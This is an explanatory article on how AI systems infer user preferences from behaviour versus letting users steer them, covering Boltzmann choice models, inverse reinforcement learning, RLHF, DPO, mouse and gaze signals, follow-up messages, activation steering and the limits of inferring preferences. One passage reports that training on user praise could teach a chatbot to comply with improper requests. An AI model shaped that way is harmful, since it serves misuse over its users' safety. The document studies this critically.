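# Human-in-the-Loop AI: Inferring What Users Want or Helping Them Steer

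## What separates systems that infer preferences from systems that help users steer?

Human-in-the-loop AI refers to systems that need input from people to operate or learn. This input may come from specialists who label X-rays, contractors paid to compare chatbot answers, or listeners who skip a song. Designers need it because users want different things and seldom fully explain what they want. Some systems estimate the rest from users' behaviour. Others let users answer questions about their preferences, see what the system has concluded about them, or set its behaviour directly. Most products combine these methods.

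The term "human-in-the-loop" leaves open how much the people involved understand or control. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, call a typical definition, which requires only human input "at some level" of the decision process, too vague to mean much in practice. They trace the idea of the loop to the control of remote machines, where sensor readings travel one way, commands travel back, and a person can be part of the circuit. Most AI decision systems have no such return path. Systems that learn from people's corrections do, and Wilson and colleagues accept the term for them, but warn that a loop that improves a machine's output does not by itself give anyone oversight of it.

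### A writing assistant and a question of length

A writing assistant can find out in several ways whether its user wants short or long answers. If she deletes three 400-word replies in a row and keeps a 90-word one, the assistant can estimate that she prefers short answers. This is passive inference, which means estimating a preference from behaviour or remarks that the person did not offer as instructions. The assistant can also ask her outright, which is elicitation. Or it can show her the line "prefers short answers" in a list of its conclusions and let her delete it, or give her a length setting and follow what she picks. When she deletes the line or changes the setting, she is steering, which means deliberately setting or correcting how the system behaves through means the system provides.

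A preference here means a disposition to choose one outcome over another, such as a short draft of an email over a long one. A user may not have a preference ready when she makes a request. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, distinguishes three situations that can look identical from outside. If a user writes only "reply to this email", the system can't tell whether she doesn't care about length, has a length in mind but hasn't said so, or has no view yet and would form one on seeing two drafts side by side. A default serves the user who doesn't care, and a question serves the one who hasn't said what she wants, but the undecided user needs something to react to.

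A person's preferences can also differ from her instructions and from what is good for her. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems produce the outcomes people intend. One goal it lists is an agent that does what a person's behaviour reveals she prefers. It raises two objections that matter for any system that learns by watching: people prefer some things that harm them, and preferences adapt to circumstances, so they are an unreliable guide to what people really want.

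An assistant's user model is whatever it stores or computes about the user and uses to adapt to her. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants built on large language models, expresses this as a formula. An ordinary agent chooses an action *a* from the state of its environment *s* and its own internal state *h*, according to a policy π(*a* | *s*, *h*). A personalised agent adds a representation of the user's preferences, *p*, so the policy becomes π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*), and the same request can produce different results for different people. The agent estimates *p* from the data it has gathered about her, acts on the estimate, and revises it based on how she responds. The formula doesn't require *p* to be something she can read, so in the writing assistant it could be the sentence "prefers short answers", a target of 120 words, or a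 pattern of activations inside a neural network.

The data are either implicit or explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system interprets as a judgement, though the user didn't intend it as one, such as a click, a pause, an edit or a follow-up message. Explicit feedback is a deliberate judgement, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Xu and colleagues describe explicit signals as highly informative but sparse, which is one reason designers rely on implicit ones. Our user may rate only one draft in fifty, but she keeps, edits or deletes every draft.

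Explicit feedback is not the same as steering, because the system may have to infer what the user wants from it. If a user gives a long draft a thumbs-down, she has stated a judgement, but the assistant must still work out whether she objected to the length, the tone or a wrong date.

### Four questions that sort any system

Because the terms overlap, it helps to put the same four questions to any system.

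1. Is the evidence behaviour or a statement?
2. Who starts the exchange?
3. Can the user see what the system concluded?
4. Can she change it and see the effect?

Ram and colleagues distinguish preferences that can be read directly from what the user expresses, such as a slider position or a stated request, from those that must be inferred. Examples and rough sketches require a good deal of inference, and behaviour not addressed to the system requires the most. They also distinguish initiative from influence. A system that asks a clarifying question takes the initiative without deciding what the user wants, whereas one that silently fills in a default decides part of it for her without seeming to take the initiative.

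To correct what a system has concluded about them, users must first be able to see it. *Toward a Unified Framework for Collaborative Design of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) proposes that users be able to accept, reject or modify an AI's suggestions at any point, but warns that without adequate explanations they cannot make informed corrections and may correct the wrong interpretation entirely. Suppose the assistant has concluded that our user dislikes detail, when she actually prefers short emails because she reads them on a phone. If she can't see that conclusion, she may keep changing the length of drafts without correcting it.

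The table applies the questions to six designs in their usual form. Individual products may differ.

| System | Behaviour or statement? | Who starts? | Can the user see the conclusion? | Can she change it and see the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music feed that learns from skips | Behaviour | The system, by recording what she plays | Rarely; she sees only the next songs | Only indirectly, by listening differently |
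| Paid rater comparing answers | Statement: a choice between two answers | The developer, who supplies the pairs | No | No; the effect appears later, in a model that other people use |
| Clarifying question | Statement: her reply | The system | In part; the question shows what is unsettled | Yes for the answer at hand, less surely afterwards |
| Chatbot memory | Both: requests to remember, and remarks made in passing | Either | Yes, where the product lists what it has saved | Often she can edit or delete an entry; the effect is harder to see |
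| Tone slider | Statement: a position on a scale | The user | Yes, as far as the position goes | Yes, in the next output |
| Editable plan | Statement: her changes to the system's draft | The system proposes, the user revises | Yes, before the work begins | Yes; the plan changes and the work should follow it |

Paid raters are hard to classify because they state their judgements openly when asked but don't steer the system. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how software turns their selections, rankings and ratings into structured preference signals, which developers use to update a model, for instance through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The raters never learn how their choices changed the model, and it eventually serves other people.

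A slider shows our user that she set the tone to "friendly", but she has to read the next draft to see how the model interprets "friendly", so it matters a great deal how soon the result appears. *LAPPI* (2025), a paper on helping people set up optimisation problems, describes slider interfaces that update their results in real time as the user adjusts the weights. It also describes questioning methods that refine a model of her preferences with each reply, and notes that both approaches still burden the user with expressing what she wants.

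### What "passive" describes

"Passive" describes the user's role. *From Explainable to Interactive AI* (Raees, Meijerink and colleagues, 2024) sets a strict standard for active involvement. An interaction counts only if it is explicit (the user can tell that it is happening and will affect the system), intentional (the user starts and controls it) and informed (the user is aware of it and does more than supply data). A shop that infers interest in a product from browsing doesn't meet this standard, and neither does a system that explains its decision but gives the user no way to act on it. Of the 268 studies first collected, 39 met the standard, and following citations added another 15. The count is low partly because of the search, since 58 of the 268 studies came from explainable AI and none of those qualified. It does not estimate how many deployed systems leave their users passive.

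Whether a user is active or passive doesn't depend on how much computation the system does. A user is passive when an assistant infers her preferred length from a running average of the drafts she saves, though this takes very little computation. She is active when she moves a length setting herself, even if it directs a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Passive users may also do a lot of work, since Raees and colleagues class people who prepare training data as passive data providers, however many hours they put in.

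A user's role can also change while the software stays the same. Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Theory of Mind in Human-in-the-Loop*, observe that the best-known human-in-the-loop systems treat people simply as a source of data, although users form a mental picture of the system and deliberately adjust their answers to guide it. For example, a user who suspects that an assistant treats saved drafts as evidence of her preferences may delete a long draft she likes, to influence what the assistant learns. The log records an ordinary deletion. She is trying to steer the assistant with a function that wasn't designed for steering, and she can only guess at the result.

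Systems that ask users questions fall between the two kinds. The user answers deliberately, as she does when she steers, but the system chooses what to ask and when. In active learning, an established method for training models with fewer labelled examples, the model picks the cases where its predictions are least certain and a person labels them. An assistant that works this way may ask about length for a month while its user would rather be asked about jargon. Answering questions also doesn't guarantee that she can see or correct what the system concludes, because it may add her answer to a hidden estimate, as it would a click, instead of showing her a revised setting.

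### Who is in whose loop

The active-learning example comes from *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), which argues that many systems labeled human-in-the-loop are actually AI-in-the-loop, meaning that a person makes the decisions and the AI assists. In its human-in-the-loop case, a video recommender, people may flag bad content or offer guidance, but the AI weighs their input and decides what to show. In its AI-in-the-loop case, a physician prescribes oral steroids to a diabetic patient with a knee injury, and the AI suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may reply that the acute pain comes first, or say that the patient never mentioned diabetes and change the prescription. Either way she decides, and the treatment would go ahead without the software.

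The distinction matters because it changes what a developer should measure. Accuracy, precision and recall suit a system that makes decisions itself. They are a poor test of a system that advises a doctor, because the outcome also depends on how the doctor interprets the advice. For that system, the developer should measure the effect on patients. Both kinds of system inherit bias from data, but an advisory system is also exposed to biases in how people interpret its output.

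This is a conceptual argument with no experiment behind it, and the boundary between its two categories is blurry. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection as automation even though humans confirm the flagged transactions, and investment advice as collaboration because a human adviser settles the strategy. But if the person confirming a transaction can overrule the machine, that person differs from the adviser only in degree. They also describe the two arrangements as nested, since open-ended tasks such as diagnosis contain well-defined subtasks such as spotting drug interactions.

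The writing assistant is an example of this nesting. Its user decides what to send, so the system as a whole is AI-in-the-loop. But one component estimates her preferred length from saved drafts, and that component takes her input and makes its own decision. She can make the final decision on every email without being able to see the user model that shaped the drafts. Natarajan and colleagues ask who controls the decision, while the four questions in the table concern who controls the conclusions about the user, and the answers can differ within one system.

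Shen and colleagues screened 34,213 publications from January 2019 to January 2024, kept 411, and sorted the work into two directions. "Aligning AI to humans" covers methods for using people's specifications to train, steer or customise a system. "Aligning humans to AI" covers how people come to understand, criticise, work with and adapt to it. The first direction groups systems that infer preferences with systems that help users steer. Steering also depends on the second, because users can hardly use a control well if they don't understand what it affects.

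Shen and colleagues found that most of the alignment papers specified human values through explicit feedback, and they list implicit feedback among the under-explored subjects. They also found that machine-learning papers relied mainly on ratings and rankings during training, while papers on human-computer interaction used a wider range of signals, including sketches, at the point of use. These findings are based on counts of research papers that predate recent chatbot features.

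### Maes and Shneiderman, 1997

The disagreement over whether systems should learn what users want by watching them or give them tools to steer is much older than chatbots. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland debated it at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts.

Maes argued for software agents, programs that know a user's habits and interests, take initiative, keep running while the user does other things, and adapt as the user's interests change. Letizia, an agent from her laboratory, tracked a person's web browsing, extracted keywords from the pages visited, and searched ahead along the links for pages the person might like. Maes argued that delegating to agents was becoming unavoidable because the web was vast, unstructured and always changing, its new users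 had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. She added that people would hand over some tasks even if they had a perfect interface, just as she would not repair her own car however good the controls were.

Shneiderman spoke for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces with rapid, incremental and reversible actions, selection by pointing, and immediate feedback. His FilmFinder displayed about 1,500 films as coloured points by year and popularity, with sliders that filtered the set within a tenth of a second. He cared most about responsibility, arguing that people who can predict what a system will do are willing to answer for the result. The press release for CHI 97 (1997), the second of the two conferences, summarised his side's case as a claim that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Shneiderman later recounted that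 Maes had cited his autofocus camera as a kind of agent, and that a colleague was using it to photograph the debate. The colleague didn't know that it focused on a small area in the centre of the frame, and almost none of his photographs were usable.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the framing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation and insisted that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting adaptive algorithms below the surface as long as the interface stayed predictable. Maes attributed much of the remaining disagreement to the kinds of problems they worked on. Shneiderman designed for professionals working with well-organised data, while she designed for untrained people on the web and deliberately chose problems where a wrong suggestion would do little harm. She also sketched a hybrid, a FilmFinder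 in which an agent highlights the regions a user seems to like. Shneiderman closed by calling for studies of real users doing real tasks, but neither of them offered a measured comparison of the two approaches on the same task.

Shneiderman read out with approval the advice on one of Maes's own slides, "Make the user model available to the user," and said he did not see this in most work on agents. Nearly thirty years later, Ram and colleagues similarly report that users of the research systems they reviewed can rarely inspect, revise and reuse what a system infers they want.

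## How does a system infer preferences from behaviour?

To infer a preference from behaviour, a system starts with a list of possible preferences and a probability for each. It adds a choice model, an assumption about how a person with each preference would act. After observing what the user does, it raises the probability of the preferences that make that action likely and lowers the probability of the others.

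A widely used choice model is the Boltzmann rule. It gives the probability that a person picks option *c* from a set of options *C* as

P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(β · *r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(β · *r*(*c′*))

where *r*(*c*) is the value of the option to her and the sum runs over every option *c′* in *C*. The number β expresses how reliably she picks what she values more. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best option. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule from the idea of a person who settles for a good enough option. If all we know is how close to the best her choices come on average, the Boltzmann rule is the distribution that assumes least about the rest.

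The update in the last step follows Bayes' rule. The new belief in a preference is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability that someone with that preference would have made the observed choice.

### Three short drafts

Suppose the writing assistant considers only two possibilities, that its user prefers short drafts or that she prefers long ones, and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. She values a draft of her preferred length at 1 and a draft of the other length at 0. She keeps a short draft, and the assistant treats this as choosing short over long.

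With β = 1, the probability of that choice is *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 0.73, for a person who prefers short answers and 1/(*e* + 1), or about 0.27, for a person who prefers long ones. The system's estimate of the probability that she prefers short answers therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.73. Each further short draft she keeps multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.72, so after three drafts the odds are about 20 to 1. With β = 0.2, each draft multiplies the odds by only 1.22.

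| Short drafts kept | Belief that she prefers short, β = 1 | Belief that she prefers short, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

At β = 0.2, she would have to keep fifteen short drafts to make the assistant as confident as three would at β = 1. How much the assistant should conclude from the same behaviour therefore depends on β, which the designer often just assumes. If her true β is 0.2 and the assistant assumes 1, three short drafts will make it 95% confident when it should be only 65% confident. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is particularly harmful, and that estimating it from the person's own behaviour helps avoid this.

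Our user never saw a long version of the email, so the assistant also had to assume that she could have asked for one and chose not to. Jeon and colleagues call these assumed options an implicit choice set, in contrast to the explicit set a person faces when someone shows her two drafts and asks which is better. Implicit sets let a system learn from almost anything a person does, but the system may get the set wrong. If our user doesn't know that the assistant can write longer drafts, her keeping a short one is much weaker evidence of what she prefers.

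Jeon and colleagues apply this reasoning to some unlikely sources. When someone switches a robot off, the implicit alternative was to let it continue, so the robot can infer that she prefers stopping there to whatever it was about to do. To compare the two, the robot has to translate "off" into something it can assign a value to, namely its movements up to that moment followed by standing still. The researchers call this translation the grounding. Neatly aligned shoes by a door are also evidence of what people want, because somebody must have made the effort to line them up.

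### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores outcomes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The reasoning is the same as with the drafts, but each option is a whole sequence of actions, called a trajectory.

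Jeon and colleagues give the example of a small grid containing a rug and a goal. A person demonstrates a path that goes around the rug and ends at the goal. She could have taken a path that crossed the rug or one that never reached the goal, so her choice is evidence that she wants both to keep off the rug and to reach the goal. If someone had instead asked her to choose between two paths that both ended at the goal, her answer could have revealed her view of the rug but nothing about the goal. A demonstration therefore usually rules out more reward functions than a single comparison does.

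A system that looks at sequences also has to value each action by what it leads to. Our user might paste a long email thread into the assistant before asking for a two-line reply. The pasting could look like a taste for detail if taken alone, but in this sequence it is a step towards a short answer that gets the facts right.

The Boltzmann rule is hard to compute because its sum runs over every trajectory the person could have taken. An editing session of twenty actions, with five options at each step, has about 95 trillion possible trajectories. Researchers therefore approximate the sum, or look for the single reward function that best fits the behaviour instead of tracking a belief about every candidate. The basic method assumes that the person acts as she would if the machine were not learning from her. In a variant called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, she knows that it is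 learning and can choose actions that teach it.

### Pooling the judgements of many raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the two-option case of the Boltzmann rule to chatbots. A paid rater sees answers A and B to the same question and picks one. The rule gives the probability that she picks A as 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))), which depends only on the difference between the answers' values, *r*(A) and *r*(B). Developers collect many of these choices and train a reward model, a network whose scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the rule. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

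The raters give explicit judgements but do not steer the system, and developers still have to infer the reasons behind each choice. The usual method also fits one reward function to everybody. Suppose 100 raters compare a short answer with an equally good long one, and 70 pick the short one. With β = 1, the best-fitting reward model scores the short answer about 0.85 higher. The scores would be the same whether every rater mildly preferred short answers and sometimes chose the long one by chance, or 70 raters firmly wanted short answers and 30 firmly wanted long ones. In either case, developers who train a chatbot on those scores push it towards short answers for all its users, including any who firmly want long ones.

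Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, describe a common shortcut called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It is simpler and needs less computation, but somebody still has to supply the pairs, so researchers have turned to the evidence that users leave behind during ordinary chatbot use.

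### Mouse movements and gaze

Only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). The figure comes from the DRIFT paper, where the sentence containing it cites only a blog post by Nebuly, a company that sells software for analysing how people use chatbots, so it is best treated as a rough industry estimate.

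Chang and colleagues studied whether mouse movements and gaze could make up for the missing ratings. They recruited 83 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers picked topics from a list, asked one or two chatbots at least three questions about each, and rated the answers. About ten times a second, a website recorded where the mouse was and, through the webcam, roughly where the worker was looking.

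The main test used 695 side-by-side comparisons. Models given only the text of the question and the answers predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% when it also had measures such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down she read. Workers tended to spend more time on answers they liked and to finish them.

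The sample limits how widely these figures apply. Chang and colleagues kept 59 of the 83 workers after removing those with poor recordings or thin summaries of their conversations, and 27 workers did 80% of the tasks. They also chose the 50 most useful measures by training on all the data, including comparisons they later used for testing, which tends to inflate accuracy. Without that step, the random forest reached 61%. The workers were also paid to read, so they may read differently from someone who skims an answer between meetings.

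If a prediction from a mouse trace is right 64% of the time, one trace shifts even odds to about 1.8 to 1. In the Boltzmann example, the assistant got about as much evidence from all three kept drafts together at β = 0.2. A mouse trace is weak evidence, but the user produces one with every answer, without extra effort.

The meaning of a worker's behaviour depends on the layout of the page. Workers read the left-hand answer faster than the right-hand one. Their mouse movements followed their gaze closely only on longer answers, where they had to scroll. On short answers the two were only weakly related, so the random forest relied more on gaze.

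Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a version of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini scored the results on a ten-point scale. Predictions from text alone improved the models by 0.12 points on average, and predictions that added mouse data improved them by 0.35. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy. The workers' actual stated preferences produced a gain of only 0.11. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the training method, which could give more weight to confident predictions but had no measure of confidence for the stated preferences. The result is therefore not evidence that mouse movements reveal preferences better than asking does.

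### Learning from the next message

Users also react in words. Using GPT-4's labels for about 89,000 real chatbot conversations, Wang and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction in 12% and signs of satisfaction in 5% (the DRIFT paper). Satisfied users mostly just carry on, while dissatisfied users often explain what is wrong.

When our user writes "make it shorter", she is giving an instruction about the email in front of her. If a developer later trains a model on the conversation, her message also becomes implicit feedback, because she didn't write it to change how the model treats future requests.

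*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) proposes self-distillation as a way to learn from users' follow-up messages without ratings, a reward model or a rewritten answer. In ordinary distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate the output probabilities of a stronger one. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher also has the user's next message.

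The method works on triples made up of the conversation so far *x*, the answer *y*, and the user's next message *o*. The model first computes the probability of each token of its answer (a token is a word or part of a word) given only *x*. It then computes the same probabilities with *o* added to the prompt, along with an instruction to use this future message as a guide. The learning signal for token *i* is the log-ratio

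*A*ᵢ = log [π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎)]

where π is the model's probability and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before *i*. If the follow-up makes a token more likely, *A*ᵢ is positive and training reinforces the token. If the follow-up makes it less likely, *A*ᵢ is negative and training suppresses it. A token whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.03, for example, gets a score of about −3.

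In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Adding that objection to the prompt makes the explanation after "YES" less likely, so training pushes it down without anyone having to label it as the mistake. In another example, when the user asks for an email to be rewritten in a formal tone, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" get strongly negative scores. If the user instead changes the subject and asks for 27 × 4, the scores stay close to zero.

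This method still infers preferences from behaviour, but nobody sets a value for β. Instead of an explicit choice model, it uses what the language model has already learned about how people react to answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, the log-ratio for a whole answer equals the answer's value to the user minus a normalising term. Real users and models won't meet those assumptions exactly, so the method depends on how well the model interprets complaints.

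Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 conversations (about 50,000 triples) from WildFeedback, a collection of real chats filtered for signs of feedback. They also trained one model on an equally large random sample of unfiltered chats. The table shows scores on three benchmarks before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge general answers, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and the hard prompts of ArenaHard-v2 are mostly mathematics and coding.

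| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, filtered | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, filtered | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT, filtered | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, filtered | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |

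Most of the gains are small. With filtered data, only the smallest model clearly declined, on the hard prompts, and it also made the largest gain elsewhere. Unfiltered chats produced a second, smaller decline on the same test. Copying the answers in the data doesn't explain the gains, because many of those answers came from older and weaker models. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9.

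They also tested whether a model could adapt to one person, using simulated users. Qwen3-8B played a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 exchanges, the trained model's summaries beat the original model's in over 85% of comparisons, and after 200 in over 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. These results show that the update can fit a model to a consistent preference when the user keeps giving feedback that reflects it. But Qwen3-8B also judged the summaries, and real users may say nothing, complain about something else or want different things on different days.

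One message can also contain several kinds of feedback. Our user might write, "The meeting is on Tuesday, not Monday. Could you add a joke? And what's the weather like in Leeds?" Self-distillation on the whole message could teach the model to put jokes in every email. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split a message into parts and use the frozen base model to classify each by how it relates to the original task. If every valid answer must have the requested property, as with the correct day, the part is a "Fix", and they use it to change the model's default behaviour. If only some valid answers have it, as with the joke, the part is a "Spec", and a separate component learns when to apply such a refinement. The weather question is a "Null", from which the model learns nothing. If the base model misclassifies the joke as a Fix, it could still end up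 in the defaults.

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) applies the same hindsight idea to shopping assistants, but also gives the teacher a label for the type of feedback and a generated explanation of it, along with the customer's next message.

### Mixed results from complaints and praise

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, give reasons to doubt that follow-up messages reliably improve a model. They tested whether the content of a complaint helps, beyond the fact that the user complained. GPT-4o-mini wrote new versions of answers that users had criticised, either from scratch or with the complaint in view. They then trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to imitate one set of new answers or the other, using conversations from two sources.

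Including the complaint improved scores in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. When trained on conversations from WildChat, the larger collection from which WildFeedback comes, Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench with the complaints and 6.38 without. On WildBench it scored 23.4 with the complaints and 28.0 without, compared with 26.0 before this training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely.

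Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample, and when Liu and colleagues read them, they found users thanking the chatbot for not refusing improper requests. Simply rewarding answers that users praise could therefore train a model to comply with such requests. Politeness can also make praise misleading. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested a small model with simulated customers who couldn't see whether their task was done. Of the examples the model learned from, 80% were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

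Feedback is also hard to find. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in 108 conversations by hand, and more than half of the later messages contained feedback. GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt they had improved, found only about 36% of the messages that people had marked as feedback.

The DRIFT experiments had more encouraging results. Wang and colleagues trained models on DPO pairs in which the rejected answer had drawn a complaint and the chosen answer was a fresh one from the model being trained. WildBench scores rose from 48.7 to 51.7 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 55.1 to 58.3 for a 14-billion-parameter model. So complaints can help on the benchmark where Liu and colleagues saw losses. The base models and training methods differ, and nobody has compared the approaches under the same conditions, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

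In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the way researchers measure improvement misses part of the benefit of user feedback. They had models revise flawed answers with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. For the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, they asked a strong language model which revision was better. It picked the corrected one in just 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's.

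Their case is strongest on artificial data, where they had planted the errors themselves and human annotators largely agreed with the automatic check of whether an error was gone (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On real conversations, the kappa was only 0.24. The check there also covered whether a revision had addressed the user's feedback, which favours a model that has seen the feedback. These experiments only tested revisions of a single answer, so they don't explain why Liu and colleagues' trained models did worse on new questions. The tests do show that a language model's judgement is a poor way to decide whether feedback was useful.

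Before running these tests, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to set aside feedback that reflected one person's taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. This left only 48% of the real feedback. If that proportion is typical, about half of users' feedback on answers would do little to improve a model for everyone, but may help adapt it to the person who gave the feedback.

### One user's repeated corrections

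*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) tries to extract that personal part from a user's past conversations. It assumes that her corrections differ from session to session but share a component that reflects how she generally wants answers to change. Our user might ask the assistant on Monday to shorten an email and fix a date, on Tuesday to shorten another and correct a name, and on Wednesday to shorten a third and drop a table. She asks for brevity in all three sessions, while the date, the name and the table each come up once.

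UPSHIFT looks for this common component in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an output. For each session *s*, it records the activations for the first answer, *h*ₛ,₀, and for an answer after the user's feedback, *h*ₛ,₁, then takes the difference, *d*ₛ = *h*ₛ,₁ − *h*ₛ,₀. It averages these differences over all the user's sessions to get a single direction, *v*. When she makes a new request, it adds α*v* to the activations, where α sets the strength of the adjustment. The model's parameters stay the same, and the old conversations don't need to be in the prompt.

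Averaging the differences reduces noise, just as averaging repeated measurements does. If each difference is the shared component plus unrelated noise, the noise in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions. With sixty sessions, as in the experiments, it would be nearly eight times smaller than in a single session. This only works if the rest of the user's corrections are unrelated from one session to the next. If she always asks for the same date format because all her emails that month concern one client, the average will keep that too.

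The researchers again tested with simulated users, building 40 from public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user in 60 four-round conversations, and another model with access to the same profile compared answers on ten new topics. The best setting raised the average Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses in paired comparisons, from 1364 to 1605 for Qwen3-8B and from 1342 to 1592 for Qwen3-32B. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of about 240 points corresponds to winning roughly four comparisons in five.

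The researchers also checked how personal the directions were by giving a user the direction computed for someone else. For Qwen3-8B, a user's own direction scored only 32 to 72 points higher than other users' directions, in a test of just five users. Ratings from separate sets of comparisons aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that much of the overall gain came from changes most of the simulated users wanted, and a smaller part from changes specific to each user.

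Wang and colleagues point out that a user's preferences may depend on the task, in which case averaging can cancel them out. If our user wants short emails and long reports, and corrects both equally often, UPSHIFT may infer that she has no preference about length. If she corrects emails more often, it may shorten her reports as well.

In this technique, which researchers call activation steering, the software does the steering rather than the user. She never sees *v*, a long list of numbers with no label such as "prefers short answers", and she can change it only by correcting drafts until the average changes.

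## When does behaviour misrepresent what a person wants?

Suppose the user who kept three short drafts was reading on her phone, where she would have kept a short draft whichever length she prefers. Her choices are then equally likely under both hypotheses, so the assistant's belief that she prefers short drafts should stay at 0.5. The assistant applies Bayes' rule correctly, but because its choice model leaves out the phone, that belief rises to 0.95 with β = 1.

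More drafts of the same kind make the error worse. After ten, the assistant's odds would be about 22,000 to 1, and she would still have given it no evidence about length.

An assistant that allows for the possibility that she is on her phone is less overconfident, but it still can't find out what she prefers. Suppose it gives even odds that she has been on her phone throughout, and assumes that people on phones keep a short draft 90% of the time whatever they prefer. After three short drafts, its belief that she prefers short drafts is 0.60. After ten, it falls to 0.53, because ten short drafts in a row are more likely if she is on her phone than if she is following a preference she acts on only 73% of the time. The assistant would learn more about her preference from one draft she kept at her desk than from ten more she kept on her phone.

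### Preferences and competence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing behaviour alone can't solve this kind of problem. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which records what she wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes her beliefs, skills and biases. The planner applied to the reward function gives her policy, *p*(*R*) = π, which is what she does in every situation. An observer sees only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, to rule out lack of data as the cause of the problem.

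Even then, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and outputs π. The Boltzmann rule produces a similar result with the writing assistant's numbers, so the problem is not limited to that planner, which may seem contrived. The table describes two users choosing between a short draft and a long one.

| User | Value of short | Value of long | β | Probability of keeping the short draft |
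|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers short, tends to pick what she prefers | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Prefers long, tends to pick what she doesn't prefer | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.73 |

The rule depends on β multiplied by the value, so reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged, and these two users remain indistinguishable however many drafts there are.

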